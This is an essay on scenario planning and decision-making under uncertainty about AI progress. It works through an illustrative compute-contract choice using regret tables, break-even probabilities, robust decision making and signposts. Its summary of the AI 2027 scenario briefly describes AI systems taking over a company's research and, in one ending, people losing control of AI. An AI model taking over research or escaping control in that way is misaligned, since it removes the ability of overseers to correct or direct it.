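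Misunderstanding probably explains some of the Linda result, but not all of it. The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman tried several versions. When one statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, 57% still rated it as less likely than her being both a bank teller and active in the movement. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on a rating-scale version. In another test, which didn't use the word "probable", 125 students could win $25 by betting on a sequence of die rolls, and 65% chose a sequence that could appear only if a shorter one on offer appeared too.

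The experiment closest to scenario planning had 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high. Students made the same error about a North American flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. They estimated a probability of 2.2% for the flood on its own and 3.1% for a California earthquake causing such a flood.

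The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people first think about how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that this higher figure raises their estimate of the chance that both happen. Each forecaster saw only one of the two questions, so none contradicted themselves. A board is in much the same position when it hears a well-told story without the outcome alone for comparison.

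A long story can also be improbable even when each step is likely. The probability of the whole story is the probability of the first step, times that of the second given the first, and so on. If a story has ten steps and each is 90% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten occur is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 80% per step, it is about 11%. Adding an eleventh step can't raise the story's probability, though it may make the story more convincing.

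The planners should therefore attach any probability to the cell, not to the story. The illustrative 40% for scenario 2 in the earlier calculation covers every way demand could grow fast while limits were tight. The chance that agents freeze payments at exactly three banks in June 2028 is tiny. If that does not happen, scenario 2 is still possible, because a cyberattack or a new law could have the same effect on usable capacity. It is also safer to estimate the probabilities before anyone writes the stories.

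Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They object to using scenarios as the main way to judge probability, partly because this favours outcomes that follow from one neat chain of events over those that can come about in many ways. For example, a data centre opens on time through a single sequence of permits, deliveries and tests, but it can open late for dozens of reasons, each too unlikely to get its own scenario.

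### "AI 2027", a single scenario in great detail

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known detailed AI scenario, tells one story almost month by month. In it, the AI systems of a fictional company called OpenBrain take over more and more of the company's research. The story has two endings. In one, people lose control of AI, and in the other a small group of executives and politicians gains unprecedented power.

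The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play the companies and governments involved, and on comments from more than 100 people. After finishing the first ending, they wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises.

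Kokotajlo and colleagues give two main reasons for the detail. Describing the whole picture makes writers notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss, and concrete claims let others check later who was right. Eli Lifland, a team member, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had found no good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through. The team also points to a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, which got many things wrong but anticipated American controls on AI chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

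"AI 2027" states predictive accuracy as its goal, so it is closer to a forecast in story form than to a planner's scenario. A compute buyer couldn't use it alone to choose between contracts, because both of its endings follow the same early and very fast progress. But its period-by-period method would work well for each of the developer's four accounts.

Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, called AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and said events were very unlikely to go exactly as described. That is true of every detailed story, including those that turn out roughly right, so it isn't a reason to reject the dates. His more serious complaint is that such stories serve as marketing for AI companies, which raise money on the belief that AGI is near, and that the stories reached Washington with little dissent.

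By November 2025, when Marcus was writing, Kokotajlo's dates had moved later, though much of the press coverage exaggerated the move. Kokotajlo and colleagues had set the story in 2027 because it was their most likely single year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance reached 50%, were somewhat later because they also allowed for long delays. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander says that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 before publication, and that the team kept 2027 partly because "it would be annoying to change". In January 2026, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected articles that had compared the old most likely year with a new median.

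The forecasts have since moved earlier again. The table shows the main changes for three milestones, and only forecasts of the same milestone are directly comparable. A leading company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A company has a superhuman AI researcher when it would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

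| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | Most likely in 2027, median 2028 |
| About January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the update's authors | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |

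The change in automated coding comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers, and its dates were slightly earlier.

The November change was much larger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model. They now also give a 35% to 65% chance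 that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from data published the same autumn. OpenAI's records of its own AI use show that the length of task its systems complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than "AI 2027" projected. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, and task length isn't the same as research speed. Both could be right if AI speeds up research mainly by doing many short tasks.

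In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks the November update goes in the right direction but too far, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Zvi also warns against any plan whose success depends on whether the crucial events come in 2027. That warning is more useful to the compute buyer than any of the dates, because the board has to sign a contract for 2029, and the dates in even careful AI scenarios moved both earlier and later within a year.

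### Writing a scenario to test a policy

The AI Futures Project now also recommends using detailed stories to test AI policy proposals. Anyone who proposes a policy should try to write a plausible scenario in which a government adopts it and the world ends up better. If nobody can write one, the proposal probably has a serious flaw.

The team found such a flaw in its own plan while writing "AI 2040: Plan A", published in July 2026. It wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. When it wrote out the events, the team saw that neither country could verify the other's compliance, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, which also changed the team's real policy priorities.

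AI Futures Project distinguishes policy scenarios, which test one plan, from scenario planning, which explores many futures. Passing the test is a minimum standard and isn't enough reason to adopt a plan. The group also acknowledges that writers may become more confident while still confused about the parts they skipped, or may grow too attached to one future. One reader objected that governments don't always follow their incentives. A planner can allow for this by giving a government's mistake a cause, such as an election or a leader's public promise.

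The compute buyer can use this test too. For each contract, the planners could try to write a believable story in which that contract turns out to be the best choice. If option B turns out best only after several lucky events in a row, the board should know that before it signs.

### Writing scenarios with language models

Planners have begun to use language models for much of this work. *A Faster Way to Build Future Scenarios* (Ramírez, Lang and colleagues, 2025, in MIT Sloan Management Review's Winter 2026 issue) describes two companies that did so: Fazer, a Finnish food company, and Unum, the British arm of an American insurer. Both companies began with their "ghost scenario", the assumptions about the future that their existing strategy relied on.

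Fazer's planners listed 15 such assumptions and chose three or four to challenge. Twenty senior staff met for a two-day workshop, and a language model then helped turn short descriptions from it into full narratives. Within two months of starting, the team had half a dozen futures. It dropped a few because they were too similar or not relevant enough. At Unum, staff in a one-day workshop worked out chains of events leading to 2040. A model then wrote narratives for the ghost scenario (Unum's default view of the future) and three alternatives, and the team made a three-minute AI-generated video of each.

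Ramírez and colleagues estimate that AI cut the time needed to produce the narratives and videos by 50% at Fazer and 40% at Unum. They had no comparison group, and two of the four work at the companies. The companies judged the results good enough to present to senior managers, but the article doesn't compare the results with scenarios people wrote without AI or measure whether the companies made better decisions.

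Both companies checked the output. Fazer asked outside experts to review its descriptions, and Unum's staff read the sources that the model cited. Fazer also asked the model why each future might not be plausible, a step any planner could copy. Another Fazer prompt asked the model to make a description "more captivating". Given the Istanbul experiment, that request is risky because it can make a future more persuasive without adding evidence for it.

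Abdelwahed and colleagues avoid language models because, they argue, the models' narratives read smoothly but often lose consistency. Their program, Polyscene, searches possible sequences of events. The analyst defines the actors, what each one wants, what each action requires and changes, and rules that must hold throughout, such as the one about the embargo and the cartel. The program then returns one scenario for each distinct outcome it can reach within a set number of events.

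In one trial, Polyscene started from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. Across its eight scenarios, five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war, including all three pairs that actually did so by the start of 2026. Five pairs drawn at random would include all three about 2% of the time. But random choice is an easy standard to beat, because some pairs were already openly hostile. The researchers also wrote the program after the wars had begun. The scenarios in a second trial, on shipping routes, included the blockage of the Suez Canal in 2021 and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea in late 2023, but not the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

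Neither study measured whether automated stories become too similar, which may be the greater danger for a set of scenarios. A model given the same prompt four times may repeat one plot, with an accident, a public outcry and a new law in each story. Companies that use the same model may also prepare for the same few futures and overlook the same alternatives. The developer's planners can test their own set by removing the titles, dates and gigawatt figures and asking a colleague to match each story to its cell. If the colleague can't, the planners should rewrite the causes.

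## Comparing the options across the scenarios

In step seven of Schwartz's procedure, the planners return to the three contracts and work out what each would earn in each scenario. In billions of dollars, the result for 2029 is:

result = 20 × gigawatts in use − all capacity costs

In scenario 2, the developer can use 4 GW. Option A provides only 2 GW, so it brings in $40 billion, costs $20 billion and leaves $20 billion. Option B has room for all 4 GW and brings in $80 billion, but the developer pays $60 billion for 6 GW, which also leaves $20 billion. Under option C, the developer takes up 2 of the 4 GW it reserved. It brings in $80 billion and pays $20 billion for the firm capacity, $4 billion in fees and $24 billion for the extra capacity, which leaves $32 billion.

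| Result in 2029, $ billion | Scenario 1 (8 GW usable) | Scenario 2 (4 GW) | Scenario 3 (3 GW) | Scenario 4 (1 GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2 GW firm | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| B: 6 GW firm | 60 | 20 | 0 | −40 |
| C: 2 GW firm, 4 GW reserved | 48 | 32 | 24 | −4 |

The regrets follow from these results. In scenario 1, the best result is $60 billion and option A's is $20 billion, so option A's regret is $40 billion.

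| Regret, $ billion | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 40 |
| B | 0 | 12 | 24 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 12 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 |

Option C is the most robust because, in every scenario, it is within $12 billion of the best option, while Options A and B can each fall $40 billion behind.

Those two regrets of $40 billion would affect the company very differently. With A in scenario 1, the developer makes $20 billion but misses another $40 billion in profit. With B in scenario 4, it loses $40 billion in cash, which could end the company. The planners should therefore show the board both tables.

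They should also say which rule they used to choose, because other reasonable rules give other answers.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst-case result (Abraham Wald's rule) | 0 | −40 | −4 | A |
| Smallest largest regret (Leonard Savage's rule) | 40 | 40 | 12 | C |
| Best average if all four scenarios are equally likely (Laplace's rule) | 15 | 10 | 25 | C |
| Best best-case result | 20 | 60 | 48 | B |

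Wald's rule selects A because of a $4 billion difference in scenario 4, and does not count the extra $28 billion that C would earn in scenario 1. Few boards would accept that trade unless a $4 billion loss could ruin them.

### What the option to expand is worth

The result for option C assumes that the developer learns which scenario it is in before it has to tell the supplier whether it wants the reserved capacity. All of C's advantage comes from being able to wait for this information, so it disappears if the information comes too late. If the developer always took the 4 GW, it would pay $12 billion more than under B for the same capacity, and if it never took it, it would pay $4 billion more than under A.

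The planners can also work out the highest reservation fee worth paying. With the illustrative probabilities from the discussion of the axes (10% for scenario 1, 40% each for scenarios 2 and 3, and 10% for scenario 4), the average results are $18 billion for A, $10 billion for B and $26.8 billion for C. Without its $4 billion in fees, C would average $30.8 billion, $12.8 billion more than A. The developer could therefore pay up to $3.2 billion per GW-year for the reservation, about three times the price in the example, before A became the better choice.

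That figure depends on which other contracts are available. A plain 4 GW contract, if a supplier offered one, would earn 40, 40, 20 and −20 in the four scenarios, an average of $26 billion, which is only $0.8 billion less than C. Much of C's apparent value comes from the gap between the 2 GW and 6 GW offers, so the board should ask for a medium-sized contract before paying for flexibility. C would still protect the company far better than the 4 GW contract in scenario 4.

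The example may also undervalue flexibility, because it has the developer learn everything at once. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) makes this criticism of electricity planning models with only two stages, one before the uncertainty is resolved and one after. Large new loads usually become certain over several rounds of planning. A contract that let the developer reserve, extend or release capacity every six months would be worth more than one with a single date for giving notice.

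### Where the board still needs a forecast

Option C is robust, but option B earns more in scenario 1, so a board confident that scenario 1 will occur should sign B. The planners can calculate how confident the board would need to be.

B earns $12 billion more than C in scenario 1. It earns $12 billion, $24 billion and $36 billion less in scenarios 2, 3 and 4, an average of $24 billion less if those three are equally likely. If p is the probability of scenario 1, B has the higher expected value when:

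12p > 24(1 − p), so p > 2/3

Two-thirds is the break-even probability, the point at which the better choice changes. The board only needs to judge whether the chance of scenario 1 is above or below it. At either 15% or 35%, for example, the board would choose C over B.

The assumption that the other three scenarios are equally likely has a limited effect on the choice between B and C. If all the remaining probability went to scenario 2, B would need a 50% chance of scenario 1 to match C. If it all went to scenario 4, B would need 75%. Below 50%, C beats B however the planners divide the rest. A director who puts scenario 1 at 10% and another who puts it at 45% would both prefer C to B, so they don't need to agree on AGI dates for this purchase. Option A beats C on average only if scenario 4 is more likely than not.

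Better forecasting would be worth more at the break-even point. With the 10-40-40-10 probabilities, a perfect forecast on the day of signing would raise the average result by only $1.6 billion, because C is already close to the best choice in every scenario. If scenario 1 had a two-thirds chance and the others shared the rest equally, the same forecast would raise it by about $8.4 billion.

Some inputs matter more than the probabilities. If a gigawatt in use earned $15 billion instead of $20 billion, C's average lead over A would shrink from $8.8 billion to $0.8 billion. The threshold between B and C would stay at two-thirds, because both contracts serve the same customers and differ only in cost. For this board, research into the future price of AI work would probably be more useful than another estimate of when AGI will arrive.

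### The dispute over giving scenarios probabilities

Many scenario planners would object to the percentages in the last few paragraphs. In the early 1970s, Ian Wilson's team at General Electric gave rough probabilities to its four scenarios for the American consumer market. Wack's team at Shell refused to do the same, and Wilson later adopted Wack's view. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) traces the refusal from Shell to Schwartz and the Global Business Network.

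The Shell tradition has practical reasons for not assigning probabilities to scenarios. A colleague remembered Wack calling probability analysis "an enemy to thinking". Once managers see a "most likely" label, they tend to plan for that scenario and neglect the others, although an unlikely one may be the most dangerous. A figure such as 35% also looks more precise than the judgement behind it. Teams can often agree that a scenario is plausible, but they rarely agree on how likely it is.

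The Government Office for Science goes further in its AI scenarios, arguing that calculating probabilities or collecting more data cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. That claim is too strong for a compute buyer, because the supply of data centres for 2029 will be much clearer by the end of 2027.

Decision analysts reply that planners can't avoid probabilities by leaving them out. *Simulation Trials vs. Scenarios* compares analysing uncertainty without probability to learning "how to swim without getting wet". It also cites the analyst Bratvold, who shares Tversky and Kahneman's worry that a few causal stories distort people's sense of what is likely. Harvard Gazette's *Putting the estimate back in estimates* (2014) reports a milder complaint from the energy researcher Granger Morgan, that forecasters often use scenarios without saying how likely those scenarios are.

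The analysts mainly argue that any choice implies weights on the scenarios. If a board signs B to earn the highest average profit, it is acting as though scenario 1 has at least an even chance, even if nobody has written that down. Writing the probability down lets a sceptical director challenge it.

Some planners who want to stay neutral assign each of the four scenarios the same probability, 25%, but that figure depends on how many scenarios the team happened to write. Splitting scenario 1 into two versions, one with an American boom and one with an Asian boom, would raise its combined share from 25% to 40% without any new evidence.

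Minimising regret requires no probabilities, but it can produce odd advice. Suppose the reservation fee rose to $5 billion per GW-year. Option C would then earn $32 billion, $16 billion and $8 billion in the first three scenarios and lose $20 billion in the fourth. Its largest regret would be $28 billion, so Savage's rule would still favour it. But a board that chose at random, with a 60% chance of signing A and a 40% chance of signing B, would average $4 billion more than C in every scenario. No set of probabilities could then justify C on average profit. A board might still choose C to avoid either extreme, but it would give up at least $4 billion on average.

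Millett has worked on more than 100 scenario projects, mostly with a method that uses probabilities, and his experience contradicts part of the Shell case. He found that managers told to treat scenarios equally come to favour the ones they find most interesting, which often reflect the company's culture or its hopes. Probabilities make them look at likely futures they would rather ignore. Millett also sells this kind of analysis, but he recommends using probabilities only when planners have the time and budget and managers are comfortable with them.

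Whether scenarios need probabilities depends on their purpose. A team that only wants to broaden its thinking can leave probabilities out, but a board choosing between contracts needs some view of likelihood. Using a break-even probability requires the least agreement, because the directors need to agree only that scenario 1 is less than 50% likely, without having to agree on an exact probability.

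### Are rough probabilities worse than none?

A planner might still fear that using bad probabilities would do more harm than using none. Dong, Talkington and Xie (2026) tested something close to this in *Transmission Expansion with Large, Discrete Data Center Realization Uncertainty*, using a simplified model of the electricity grid in the Mid-Atlantic United States. Developers had proposed seven data centres of 3 GW each, and planners had to decide how much to strengthen the power lines before knowing which would go ahead.

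One plan was based on all 128 combinations of built and cancelled projects, weighted by probability. Another was designed for the worst combination, which meant preparing for all seven projects. The others included only projects whose probability met a cut-off, such as 50%. Dong and colleagues then calculated each plan's costs when the assumed probabilities were right and when they were wrong, counting each megawatt-hour of unmet demand as a $10,000 loss.

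| Plan | Average yearly cost, right probabilities | Average yearly cost, wrong probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh every combination | $31 million | $37 million |
| Prepare for the worst case | $44 million | $44 million |
| Include projects at least 30% likely | $73 million | $217 million |
| Include projects at least 50% likely | $220 million | $447 million |
| Include projects at least 80% likely | $499 million | $701 million |

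Even when its probabilities were wrong, the weighted plan cost less than the worst-case plan in 82% of about 157,000 comparisons. The cut-off plans did badly because they treated a 30% chance as a certainty that the project would fail. A company that plans for a single forecast of AI demand makes the same mistake of treating an uncertain outcome as certain.

The test favoured the use of probabilities in two ways. Dong and colleagues drew the assumed and the true probabilities from the same four values, so the planners were too optimistic about as often as they were too pessimistic. They also treated the outcome for each data centre as independent of the others. In reality, a fall in AI demand could cancel all seven at once, and forecasters' errors may all be in the same direction. The weighted plan also left some demand unmet, whereas the worst-case plan never did. Rough probabilities are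 probably better than none for the developer, but it should check whether its choice would still be sound if the probabilities were all much too high or all much too low.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making (RDM) is a method for people who can't agree on probabilities or on the right model. It uses a model to find out when a plan would fail, rather than to predict what will happen. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed it at RAND, where analysts had argued in the 1980s about combat simulations that nobody could validate. When a British fleet set out for the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war, but the modellers declined and said that their models gave "insight", not predictions.

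The analysts start with the options, the uncertain factors, a model that links them and a definition of failure. They run each option through thousands of combinations of the uncertain factors. A search program looks for the simplest description of the combinations in which an option fails, such as "demand below 3 GW". Each description becomes a scenario, so the scenarios come at the end of the analysis instead of the beginning. The analysts then change the options to fix the weaknesses and run the model again.

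The developer's example is simple enough to do this with algebra. Suppose the planners vary both demand and the revenue from each gigawatt in use, and count a contract as failing if it loses money in 2029. Option A fails when its capacity brings in less than $20 billion, B when its capacity brings in less than $60 billion, and C when its first two gigawatts bring in less than $24 billion.

| Revenue per GW in use | A loses money below | B loses money below | C loses money below |
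|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 1 GW | 3 GW | 1.2 GW |
| $15 billion | 1.3 GW | 4 GW | 1.6 GW |
| $12 billion | 1.7 GW | 5 GW | 2 GW |

All four scenarios assumed $20 billion, so none of them covered the danger of a price war. If prices fell by 40%, option B would lose $12 billion in scenario 2, even if customers filled 4 GW of capacity. The planners should also show the board this case.

They can also look for a better contract. In scenario 1, customers want 8 GW but the largest contract provides only 6 GW. If the supplier would reserve 6 GW instead of 4 GW at the same prices, the new contract would earn 62, 30, 22 and −6 ($ billion) in the four scenarios. When all four contracts are compared, its largest regret would be $6 billion, against $14 billion for C.

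A much larger application began in 2010 on the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people and more than 4.5 million acres of farmland. The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states wanted to know whether the river could meet demand until 2060. They combined past river flows and climate projections with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules, which gave 23,508 futures.

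One test was whether the water in Lake Mead, the river's largest reservoir, stayed above 1,000 feet. The search found that the downstream states were in danger if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. The historical record includes such conditions.

The team then tested four packages of measures such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. In the model, managers added measures only when reservoir levels or river flow fell below set values. In the futures with declining flow, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmental measures cost about $5 billion but protected the lake less effectively.

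In follow-up work, RAND researchers compared these flexible plans with two fixed ones. Carrying on as before led to high regret in dry futures, and building everything at once led to high regret in wet ones. The flexible plans did reasonably well in both, but none was best everywhere. The researchers also found a break-even probability of about 30% for a severe decline in flow. If the managers thought the decline was at least that likely, all four packages would probably be inadequate, and the region would need larger changes such as new water markets. The method was designed to work without agreed probabilities, but the managers still had to judge whether the probability of a severe decline reached that threshold.

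RDM can also introduce hidden weights through the range of values tested. If the developer's planners tested demand evenly from 0 to 8 GW, with revenue of $20 billion per gigawatt, option B would lose money in about 38% of the runs. If they tested it from 2 to 8 GW, it would lose money in about 17%. Neither figure is the probability of a loss, because both depend on the range the planners chose. In both cases option B loses money when demand is below 3 GW, so the planners should report that threshold instead. The method also needs a model that people trust, which a small organisation may not be able to afford.

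Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that methods of this kind could also help experts, officials and the public talk to one another again, because people can agree on a plan without sharing a view of the future. Most uses of these methods in AI planning are still proposals. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends RDM to governments choosing which emergency capabilities to build. Because a broad set of AI scenarios would produce far more needs than any budget could cover, the paper suggests favouring capabilities that are useful in many futures and those that protect cheaply against the worst ones.

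### Should governments prepare mainly for early AGI?

Governments make a similar comparison when they decide how much to spend on preparing for AGI that may arrive early, late or never. Sarma and colleagues set out the arguments on each side.

The argument for giving early arrival extra weight is that preparing too late would be worse than preparing too early. If AGI came in the early 2030s and governments weren't ready, companies could release dangerous systems without safeguards, and officials would have to improvise rules. If AGI came in 2050 instead, a government that had prepared in the 2020s would have paid for testing laboratories, skilled staff and monitoring earlier than necessary, but these would be useful anyway.

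The case against early preparation is that it takes money from present problems and can lead to premature rules, which can favour large companies over start-ups, hold back open-source developers and block defensive uses of AI. People tend to underestimate these drawbacks because they are spread out and slow to appear, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. The argument from regret can also justify almost any amount of spending.

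A programme that costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of harm if AGI came early is worth funding if the probability of early AGI is above 1%. If the estimate of harm prevented rises to $10 trillion, the break-even probability drops to 0.01%, which hardly anyone could rule out. The dispute is therefore more about how much harm a particular programme would prevent than about when AGI will arrive, since an expensive programme that doesn't work isn't worth funding at any probability.

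Sarma and colleagues would start with measures that help whenever AGI arrives, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems. They would label measures that make sense only under a particular timeline, so that officials know which ones to reconsider when the evidence changes. For security, however, they advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability would be far worse than building the means to test for it too soon.

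This is sensible advice for cheap measures, but it gets harder to follow as costs rise. A testing laboratory and a hospital may both be useful in every scenario and still compete for the same money. To rank them, a government has to estimate, at least roughly, how likely early AGI is. It also has to count harm to the whole public, which the developer's tables omit because they include only the company's profits.

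## Choosing warning signs and dates for revisiting the decision

Option C is the most robust contract only if the developer learns in time whether it needs the 4 GW it has reserved. In step eight of Schwartz's procedure, planners choose signposts to watch, set a trigger for each and fix dates for revisiting the decision.

### When the warning comes too late

Suppose the date for giving notice passes before the board knows anything useful, and the board takes up none of the reserved capacity. The developer then has 2 GW, just as it would under option A, but has also paid $4 billion in fees. Option C earns $16 billion in scenarios 1, 2 and 3 and loses $4 billion in scenario 4. Its largest regret rises from $12 billion to $44 billion, compared with $40 billion for both A and B, so it goes from being the most robust option to the least robust.

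Planners can work out how early a warning has to come. Let S be the date when a signpost reaches its trigger and T the date when the capacity must be running. Between the two, somebody has to publish the figure, the board has to decide and the supplier has to deliver. The capacity arrives in time only if:

T − S ≥ publication time + decision time + delivery time

The left side is the warning time. It has to exceed the delivery time, with enough to spare for the other two delays.

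The developer needs its capacity on 1 January 2029. If the supplier requires 12 months' notice, the accounts take six weeks and the board needs another month, the signpost must reach its trigger by mid-October 2027, so the last full quarter the board can use ends on 30 September.

Early signals are also weak. In this invented example, the developer's customers fill 1 GW in December 2026, and demand reaches either 8 GW or 3 GW by mid-2029. If demand grows at a steady rate, the two paths separate slowly.

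| Notice the supplier wants | Last usable quarter ends | Demand on the fast path | Demand on the slow path | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | March 2027 | 1.23 GW | 1.12 GW | 10% |
| 12 months | September 2027 | 1.87 GW | 1.39 GW | 34% |
| 6 months | March 2028 | 2.83 GW | 1.73 GW | 63% |

Anthropic's quarterly growth rate fell by two-thirds between two quarters of 2026, so ordinary variation could easily hide a 10% gap. The board should negotiate the notice period as well as the price, because a shorter notice period would let it decide with much better information.

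If the supplier accepts late notice, C can still beat A after a delay. In scenario 1, each month without the reserved 4 GW costs the developer about $2.7 billion, but C still beats A if that capacity runs for more than six and a half weeks of 2029. In scenario 3, the developer needs only one of the reserved gigawatts, and C beats A only if that gigawatt runs for more than half the year.

### How sure the board needs to be

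Once the developer has paid the fee, taking up a reserved gigawatt costs $12 billion and brings in $20 billion if customers fill it. It is worth taking up when the probability of that is above 12/20, or 60%. If revenue were $15 billion per gigawatt, the threshold would be 80%.

Under the illustrative probabilities used earlier (10%, 40%, 40% and 10% for the four scenarios), there is a 90% chance that customers will fill a third gigawatt, so the board should take it up even without new evidence. Customers will fill the fourth only if growth is fast, which has a 50% chance, so the board needs some evidence before taking it up. They will fill the fifth and sixth only in scenario 1.

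Some information can't arrive before the notice date. In the draft story for scenario 2, the accident that leads to tight limits happens in June 2028, six months after that date. On the notice date, the board may know that demand is growing fast, but it can only guess about limits. The table shows what option C earns if the board applies the 60% rule to what it knows, and what it earns if the board lets the date pass.

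| What the board knows at the notice date | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand and limits | 48 | 32 | 24 | −4 | 26.8 | 12 |
| Demand only | 32 | 32 | 24 | −16 | 24 | 28 |
| Neither, and it takes up 1 GW | 24 | 24 | 24 | −16 | 20 | 36 |
| Neither, and it takes up nothing | 16 | 16 | 16 | −4 | 14 | 44 |

Option A averages $18 billion. Most of the benefit comes from knowing about demand, so the planners should spend most of their effort learning about it. The board should also decide now what it will do if the notice date arrives without a clear signal. Taking up one gigawatt on a guess earns $6 billion more on average than doing nothing.

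### Picking the signposts

A signpost is useful only if its readings are likely to differ between scenarios. The number of people who use AI might not qualify, because it might rise just as quickly under slow growth in paid demand as under fast growth. Planners can measure this by estimating how much more likely a reading is in one scenario than in another. For the fourth gigawatt, the board starts at even odds of fast growth and needs to reach 60%, or odds of 3 to 2, so the reading must be at least 1.5 times as likely under fast growth as under slow growth. For the fifth and sixth, it starts at odds of 1 to 9 and needs evidence 13.5 times as likely in scenario 1 as in the others, which few single figures can provide.

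The signpost must also change early enough to meet the timing rule, and someone without a stake in the result should measure it. A grid operator's record of connection dates is better evidence than a supplier's assurance that its site is on schedule. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta entered a public chatbot ranking with a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that differed substantially from the one it released.

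Finally, the planners need to name the action each trigger would prompt. If nobody can say what the company would do differently when a figure reaches 50%, the planners can stop collecting it.

The table applies these tests to the developer. The triggers, actions and dates are illustrative.

| Signpost | Value in December 2026 | Trigger | Action | Latest useful date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's revenue | $20 billion a year (invented) | $32 billion a year in the third quarter of 2027 | Take up the fourth gigawatt as well as the third | 31 December 2027 |
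| Price of rented AI chips | Up roughly 30% this year | Suppliers offer 2029 capacity below $12 billion per GW-year | Let the reservation lapse and rent instead | 31 December 2027 |
| Grid connection | Five to ten years' wait in many places | The supplier's connection date slips past 1 January 2029 | Book capacity at another site | 30 June 2027 |
| Length of tasks AI agents complete | Growing, but more slowly than "AI 2027" projected | Agents finish multiweek software projects alone | Ask for a larger reservation | 30 June 2027 |
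| AI's share of AI research work | No agreed public measure | More than 50% | Rewrite the scenarios and compare the contracts again | 30 September 2027 |
| Laws | An American rule restricts chip exports, not sales of models | The United States or the EU requires a licence to sell the strongest models | If revenue has missed its trigger, take up nothing | 31 December 2027 |

The revenue trigger is equivalent to 1.6 GW of demand, about halfway between the fast and slow paths in September 2027. The developer should add the value of the orders it turns away to its revenue, because a shortage of capacity would keep revenue below demand. Its revenue also reflects its market share, so a planner who watches only one company can misjudge the market. In October 2026, for example, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quoted a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections,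 although Anthropic's was still growing fast.

Revenue is the most relevant signpost but also a late one. If companies start to buy AI agents in bulk only in early 2028, as in scenario 2, the September 2027 accounts will show little. The length of tasks agents complete should change sooner, but it is less closely linked to sales. Chip prices are ambiguous because they rise both when demand is strong and when supply is short, though either is a reason to keep the reservation.

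### Should a trigger lead to action automatically?

Sarma and colleagues suggest two of the triggers in the table. They advise anyone whose plans assume AGI is far off to revise them once AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own, or once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

They also advise governments to match each trigger to the stage that matters for the policy: the first demonstration of a capability, its deployment, or its effect on the economy. Security measures should depend on the capability itself. A model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody sells it, so officials need to be able to test models before release. Help for displaced workers can wait for measured changes in jobs, wages and productivity. Support for research needs no trigger, because stopping and restarting it is expensive.

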